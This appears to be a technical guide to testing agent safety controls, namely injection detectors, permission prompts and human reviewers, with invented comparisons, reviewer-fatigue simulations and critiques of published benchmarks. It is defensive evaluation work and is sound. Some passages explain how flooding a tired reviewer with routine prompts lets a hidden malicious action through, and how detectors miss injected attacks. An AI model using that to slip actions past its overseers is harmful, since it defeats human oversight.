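Three versions of a language model, told to act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer, labelled the same actions with moderate agreement (Fleiss' kappa of 0.52). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. Some of the disagreement comes from their assigned attitudes to risk, so 0.52 doesn't estimate how often people would disagree. The three experts who labelled cases for Jing and colleagues reached 0.91, but they had a written policy and evidence of permission for each request.

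Turan then simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action until reaching a capacity *C*. After *n* reviews, where *n* is greater than *C*, the chance of catching one is:

reliability = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*)]

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is 100% reliable for the first 25 reviews. Reliability falls to 50% by the fiftieth review and stays at 20% from the sixty-fifth on. Turan varied how many actions the guard sent to this reviewer.

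| Reviewer capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that ran at that share | Dangerous actions that ran when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking a reviewer about a dangerous action is never worse than letting it run. But asking about routine actions does harm because it uses up attention the reviewer needs for dangerous ones. An attacker can exploit this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, a guard that referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A guard that referred 26% never let it through until there were about 100 harmless ones.

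Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people, and says that the advantage of asking less follows directly from it. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers from fatigue, even after a break. Anthropic's results support a decline with repeated prompts but not this curve, because its testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. *Approve What, Exactly?* reports a similar simulation, in which changing the assumed fatigue changed which policy was safest. It concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are about the actions that matter.

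An organisation therefore shouldn't adopt 64% or 72% as a target. The simulation gives a reason to measure reviewers' miss rates at several workloads, because the rate at five prompts a day may differ from the rate at 500.

### What to log

The log should contain enough data to calculate both reviewer rates and how long reviews take. For *prompts per task*, the tester should count legitimate tasks separately and report the spread as well as the average. An average of 0.75 could mean that most tasks trigger one prompt or that a few trigger ten.

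*Waiting time* includes how long a request waits before someone opens it and how long that person then takes to answer. In *Habituation at the Gate*, review time rose about 3.5-fold while reviewers commented less, which suggests longer queues and less inspection. If only the total were reported, readers could mistake the increase for more careful review.

The *approval rate* is most useful when broken down by type of request, by reviewer and by how many prompts the reviewer has already answered. If people approve every request of one type, that type may suit a narrow allow rule. A rate that rises during the day may indicate fatigue. *Unanswered prompts* need a separate count, because treating them as denials would make reviewers look stricter than they are.

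None of these shows whether the answers were right. To find false denials, someone can check every denied request against the policy, since denials are usually few. The same approach doesn't work for finding false approvals, because real attacks are too rare. The tester can instead add *seeded cases*, which are prompts with a known right answer. Approving a dangerous one should run nothing, as in Anthropic's experiment. The seeded cases should include legitimate requests that resemble attacks, as well as attacks.

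Seeded attacks should appear both early and late in a session, and rarely enough that reviewers don't come to expect them. Estimating the miss rate precisely takes many seeded attacks. If reviewers approve 14 of 100, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 22%, and it is wider if only a few people did the reviewing.

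## Comparing controls and reporting the results

Once a tester knows how each control handles every class of request, they can compare controls in three sound ways. They can plot both error rates at every strictness setting, compare attack success at one agreed false block rate, or weight each error by the harm it causes. The best choice depends on how much the organisation has already decided about its own use.

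### Three controls tested on the same requests

Suppose a tester sends the same 1,000 legitimate requests and 200 attacks to each of three controls and gets these invented results. Under the policy, every legitimate request should run immediately. Every attack that runs does harm.

| Control | Benign allowed | Benign asked | Benign refused | Attacks allowed | Attacks asked | Attacks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
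| A | 985 | 10 | 5 | 30 | 40 | 130 |
| B | 860 | 0 | 140 | 6 | 0 | 194 |
| C | 800 | 195 | 5 | 4 | 176 | 20 |

The next table adds the reviewer, using the two-stage formulas. The careful reviewer stops 90% of the attacks they are shown, and the careless one stops 14%, which is about the share that Anthropic's testers stopped. Both approve every legitimate request.

| Result | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
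| False block rate | 0.5% | 14% | 0.5% |
| Unnecessary approval rate | 1% | 0% | 19.5% |
| Attack success, careful reviewer | 17% | 3% | 10.8% |
| Attack success, careless reviewer | 32.2% | 3% | 77.7% |
| Attack success, nobody answers | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| Legitimate requests that never run, nobody answers | 1.5% | 14% | 20% |

B lets through the fewest attacks with either reviewer, so it would rank first in a test that included only attacks. But it also refuses one legitimate request in seven. B suits an agent that works unattended and could do great damage, provided staff have another way to get the blocked work done.

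Control A suits an agent that handles many small, reversible actions. It rarely interrupts anyone, but 15% of attacks run before a person sees them, so the agent also needs other protection, such as backups or spending limits.

C suits a low-volume agent with an attentive reviewer. If the agent proposes 30 changes a day to a company's servers, about six will need approval. At 1,000 requests a day, the reviewer would get 195 prompts, which would take about half an hour at the nine seconds per prompt that Yan measured. C is a poor choice for unattended work, where it would stop more legitimate requests than B. C's 2% attack success rate is no real advantage over B's 3%, since the difference is only two attacks.

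The tester can also calculate what share of attacks C's reviewer must stop for C to be safer than A. If reviewers miss a share *m* of the attacks they see, A lets through 30 + 40*m* attacks and C lets through 4 + 176*m*. These are equal when *m* is about 19%, so C's reviewer must stop more than about 81% of attacks. Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% even early in a session. Using one miss rate for both controls favors C, because its reviewer sees almost 20 times as many legitimate prompts and will probably tire sooner.

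### Plotting every strictness setting

Many classifiers give each request a score, and the control refuses requests that score above a threshold. The tester can apply every possible threshold to the saved scores and plot the share of attacks caught against the false block rate. This plot is called a *ROC curve*. The area under it, or *AUC*, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate request. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, and an AUC of 1 means perfect separation.

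The curve is most useful to people who are developing a classifier or choosing one to tune, before they settle on a threshold. It can also show that no threshold will work. *PIDS-Bench* tested three types of injection detector across the full range of thresholds. No threshold gave both an F1 score of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on harmless, security-related prompts from public sources. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the share of attacks caught and the share of alarms that are correct. Even at the most favourable threshold for each type, the false-positive rate averaged between 22.6% and 27.7%, so these detectors need different training.

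The area under the curve is a poor basis for a purchase, because it includes settings that nobody would use. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore evaluates a detector's ranking of prompts separately from its decisions under a limit on false positives. Two invented detectors show how far these can diverge:

- Detector X scores half the attacks above every legitimate request and mixes the rest in at random. Its AUC is 0.75, and it catches about half the attacks at a 1% false block rate.
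- Detector Y scores 5% of legitimate requests above every attack and the other 95% below every attack. Its AUC is 0.95, but it catches nothing at a 1% false block rate.

A fixed set of permission rules has no threshold to vary, so it gives a single point on the plot. A control that can ask has two thresholds, one for asking and one for refusing, so the tester can draw a separate curve for each referral rate the organisation would consider.

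### Comparing attack success at an agreed false block rate

If an organisation knows what rate of false blocks its users will tolerate, the tester can set every control to that rate and compare how many attacks get through. A tester who compares controls at their default settings can mistake a stricter setting for a better detector, as Shang and colleagues showed when they rescored one guard. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that an injection detector called PromptGuard caught 22.8% of attacks at its default threshold, where it wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless inputs. With the threshold adjusted so that it wrongly flagged no more than 1%, it caught 12.8% of attacks.

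For controls that can prompt for approval, the organisation also has to agree on a limit for unnecessary prompts. A and C have the same false block rate, but C prompts for approval on 19.5% of legitimate requests. If the limits were 1% for false blocks and 2% for unnecessary prompts, only A would qualify. B might qualify at a looser setting, so the tester should try one before rejecting B.

A comparison of detectors holds only for the kind of text in the test. Liu (2026) compared 15 injection detectors at a 1% false-positive rate in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. For two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, Liu replayed each task's correct tool calls without a language model or any attack, so every output was benign. Liu then planted attacks, replayed the calls and labeled every output that changed as injected. The third benchmark, BIPIA, hides attacks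 in emails, tables and programming answers.

| Detector | Benign AgentDojo outputs flagged at default setting | BIPIA attacks caught at 1% | AgentDojo attacks caught at 1% | τ-bench attacks caught at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
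| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard was the best of the 15 on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which probably explains much of the difference. PIGuard also gave the maximum score, 1.00, to a harmless message confirming a password change, so no usable threshold would let that message through.

The ranking of detectors by false-positive rate was similar on the two agent benchmarks, with a Kendall's τ of 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The ranking by share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate was less consistent, with a τ of 0.28. A team should therefore ideally repeat both parts of a published comparison on its own agent's data, or at least the attack part if it can't repeat both.

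### Fixing the threshold before the test

Liu chose each 1% threshold on the same benign outputs used to score the detector, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. An organisation deploying one has to choose the threshold before it sees the traffic. To imitate this, the tester can do the following:

1. Split the labelled requests into a tuning set and a test set, keeping requests from the same source together.
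2. Choose the threshold that gives the agreed false block rate on the tuning set.
3. Run the test set once at that threshold, and report the false block rate it gives there, even if it misses the target.

If the target false-block rate is 1% and the test gives 1.6%, the tester should report 1.6%. Loosening the threshold afterwards to reach 1% would turn the test set into a second tuning set.

The tuning set has to be large. One of Liu's AgentDojo sets has 585 benign outputs, so a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate depends on the five or six with the highest scores. Even if all 585 outputs were independent, five false alarms would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.4% to 2%.

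A threshold is also specific to one trained version of a detector. *PIDS-Bench* reports five training runs of the same DeBERTa detector with different random seeds, in which the threshold that gave the best F1 on the tuning data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A supplier's update could therefore change the false block rate even if the customer kept the same threshold, so the tester should repeat the tuning after each update.

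Document length can have the same effect. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector that splits a document into overlapping windows and flags the document if any window exceeds the threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate per window, a 2,000-word document with 402 windows has a 98% chance of a false alarm if errors are independent. Keeping the rate for the whole document at 1% would require a rate of about 0.0025% per window. The detector still ranked documents of that length almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9978, so the problem was the fixed threshold. The tuning set therefore needs documents as long as those the agent will read.

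### Weighting errors by cost

An organisation that can estimate its losses doesn't need to agree on a false block rate first. It can calculate the expected cost of each control:

cost = (attacks × attack success × cost of a successful attack) + (legitimate requests × false block rate × cost of a false block) + (prompts × cost of a prompt)

Suppose the agent receives 10,000 legitimate requests and 10 attacks a month, a false block costs $10, and a prompt costs $1. The table gives the monthly cost of each control to the nearest $100.

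| Cost of a successful attack | Reviewer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Careful | **$2,300** | $14,300 | $3,500 |
| $1,000 | Careless | **$3,800** | $14,300 | $10,200 |
| $5,000 | Careful | $9,100 | $15,500 | **$7,900** |
| $5,000 | Careless | $16,700 | **$15,500** | $41,300 |
| $50,000 | Careful | $85,600 | **$29,000** | $56,500 |
| $50,000 | Careless | $161,600 | **$29,000** | $390,900 |

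With the careful reviewer, A is cheapest if an attack costs less than about $3,000, C is cheapest from there to about $14,800, and B is cheapest above that. With the careless reviewer, C is never cheapest, and B becomes cheaper than A at about $4,600. These break-even points are more useful than the totals, because few organisations can estimate the cost of an attack to within a factor of two. If one control is cheapest across the whole plausible range, the uncertainty doesn't affect the choice.

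The weights have to reflect the expected mix of traffic, which may be very different from the mix in the test. For example, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that accepting the "harmless" verdicts of CASCADE's model reviewer would remove 57 false positives but miss 33 attacks. With the test's mix, that is worthwhile if a missed attack is less than 1.7 times as harmful as a needless referral. If one request in a hundred were hostile and the rates stayed the same, that threshold would rise to about 390 times.

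A cost comparison applies to one deployment. It can't show which control in a published benchmark is best overall, because the benchmark's readers have different losses, reviewers and traffic.

### Checking a combined score with two trivial controls

Many benchmarks combine false blocks and missed attacks into one score. A tester can check the scoring formula by applying it to a control that allows everything and one that blocks everything. If the formula ranks either one above a usable control, it is unsuitable for choosing between products.

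| Score | Allow everything | Refuse everything | A real control, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one request in 100 hostile | 99% | 1% | – |
| Accuracy, CASCADE's test texts | 30.4% | 69.6% | 71.1% (rules alone) |
| F1, CASCADE's test texts | 0% | 82.1% | 74.6% (rules alone) |
| Balanced accuracy, any mix | 50% | 50% | 71.6% (Azure's firewall) |

On CASCADE's texts, a control that refuses everything gets a higher F1 score than the rules alone. Most of the texts were malicious, so most of its refusals were correct, and F1 doesn't count correctly allowed requests. Refusing everything and allowing everything both rank low on balanced accuracy, though that measure overstated how well Azure's firewall performed.

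When comparing controls that can refer decisions to a person, the tester should also include one that refers everything. Some scoring rules count a referred attack as stopped and a referred legitimate request as not blocked. Under such a rule, this control gets a perfect score even though the person makes every decision.

A trivial control can legitimately have the lowest cost. At the costs assumed above, allowing everything is cheapest if a successful attack costs less than about $70, in which case the control isn't worth having. Refusing everything is cheaper than B if a successful attack costs more than about $287,000, which suggests the organisation shouldn't run the agent with any of these controls.

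### AgentShield's penalty for over-refusal

The *AgentShield Benchmark* ranks seven products for protecting agents, using 537 test cases. Of these, 65 are legitimate requests. It subtracts a penalty for false blocks from a score for everything else:

score = *G* − 40 × FPR^1.3

FPR is the share of legitimate requests blocked, as a fraction between 0 and 1. *G* is a weighted geometric mean of the results for prompt injection (weight 20), data exfiltration (15), tool abuse (15), jailbreaks (10), attacks between agents (10), speed (10) and false claims of authority (5). The page's description doesn't make entirely clear whether the over-refusal category also counts towards *G*. Leaving that category out reproduces five of the seven published scores to one decimal place, if those products got full marks for speed.

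Blocking half of legitimate requests lowers a control's score by about 16 points, and blocking all of them lowers it by 40. If every test outside the over-refusal category is an attack, a control that instantly refused everything would score 60 and rank fifth, ahead of three of the products. One of those, ClawGuard, scored 38.9 although it blocked no legitimate requests. Its low score is understandable, since it stopped only 17.5% of the tool-abuse cases, but people could still use an agent with ClawGuard in place, whereas an agent whose every request is refused is useless. The formula appropriately gives 0 to a control that allows everything, but it scores one that refuses everything too highly.

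The exponent also makes the penalty for small false block rates very small. A control that blocks 5% of legitimate requests loses only 0.8 points, even though at that rate about 40% of ten-call tasks would have at least one false block if errors were independent.

AgentGuard ranked first with a score of 98.4. It blocked none of the 65 legitimate requests, but with so few requests, its true false-block rate on similar ones could still be as high as about 4.5%. The benchmark's maintainer, who posts on Hacker News as doronp, disclosed there that he also runs AgentGuard. The product was not tested under the standard procedure used for other products, but under one in which the vendor commits to a fingerprint of its model, receives a random seed, runs the tests itself and signs the results. This makes it harder to swap models or alter results afterwards, but it can't stop a vendor from tuning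 a product to tests it has already seen, and here the vendor wrote the tests. The maintainer has published the test cases and scoring code, so others can rerun the comparison. Until someone independent does, the ranking is weak evidence that AgentGuard is better than its competitors.

### No false block measure in the IETF draft

In July 2026, four China Mobile employees submitted a draft to the benchmarking group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes 55 measures, each defined as the share of test cases an agent passes. The draft is an individual proposal, not an IETF standard, and expires in January 2027.

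None of the 55 measures counts legitimate requests that the agent or its controls refuse. The closest one checks whether the agent correctly labels operations as low, medium or high risk. Others check whether the agent asks for approval of medium-risk operations and lets users approve low-risk ones in batches, but not how often it asks unnecessarily.

Adding a false block measure would be easy, because testers could run the low-risk operations from the labelling test and count those that fail. But it would have little effect on a weighted average. Han and colleagues average the measures within each of four categories, then take a weighted average of the categories. In their example, the category covering interactions has 27% of the weight, shared equally among its 14 measures. If a false block measure were added to that category, an agent that refused every legitimate request would lose 1.8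 points out of 100 for doing so. It would work better to set a separate limit on false blocks that an agent has to meet whatever its total score.

### A reporting checklist

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş draw up ten items for anyone publishing a test of a multi-stage detector. In plain terms, they are:

1. The rule that reduces allow, ask and refuse to two classes, and the number of requests with each outcome.
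2. The referral rate and the share of refusals that were correct.
3. The sources of the test requests, how many derive from other requests, and separate results for each source.
4. The score of a baseline that sees only wrappers, templates or other traces of how the test was built.
5. The original of each derived request, with the results for both.
6. Duplicates and any overlap with the control's training or reference data, with results recalculated without them.
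7. Evidence that the configurations share the components they are supposed to share, and that each stage received the right kind of input.
8. Whether earlier requests affect later decisions, including any warm-up period and the results for repeated requests.
9. The output for every request, with the threshold in force and the score behind the decision.
10. The method of choosing the threshold, and the data used.

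A test of an agent control needs several more:

11. The written policy, the people who labelled the requests, and the number of disputed cases they dropped.
12. The outcome counts by right answer, with "ask" as one of the right answers.
13. The unit of each rate (call, task or session), and the share of tasks with at least one false block.
14. The reviewer's assumed or measured miss rate and false denial rate, the time limit for answers, and what happens when nobody answers.
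15. An interval for each rate that allows for related requests.
16. The exact versions of the control, the agent and its model.

For item 6, a tester should compare requests that also appear in the system's reference set with new requests of the same kind, because the overall results can hide the effect of the overlap. In the CASCADE test, 412 of the 561 distinct reference texts that the system used for comparison also appeared in the test set. Removing the overlapping requests slightly improved the overall results, but most of those requests were unwrapped texts, which are the hardest kind for CASCADE. Among unwrapped malicious texts, the pipeline flagged 92.4% of those in the reference set and 83.2% of the others.

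### Why readers need the record of each request

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could trace why CASCADE's block threshold produced no refusals after the first 48 requests because they had saved the decision for each request in order, and because the test set happened to contain 1,120 groups of identical texts. In 13 of those groups, the pipeline had treated one copy differently from the others, and that copy was always among the first 48 requests.

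The warm-up period that causes this lasts 50 requests by default. If such a system were restarted every morning, it could treat the first requests of each day differently from the rest. The log didn't include the threshold applied to each request, so the researchers couldn't establish the later block threshold or which of the two behaviours was intended.

The configuration files did not reliably show which threshold was in use, so a log was still needed. The code contained four candidate values for the threshold that sends a text to a person: 0.36, 0.37, 0.42 and 0.49. The researchers identified 0.36 from the saved scores, because two automatic adjustments had left clusters of scores at fixed distances below it. The deployment files gave the wrong values, 0.42 and 0.49.

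Request-level records can also help correct larger mistakes. The first version of the same paper presented the results of the rules alone as the results of the complete system.

The simplest way to test for order effects is to place the same 20 or so requests, both benign and hostile, at the start, middle and end of the run, and then repeat the run in a different order after a restart. If the control uses no randomness and has no reason to remember earlier requests, it should make the same decision on each request every time.
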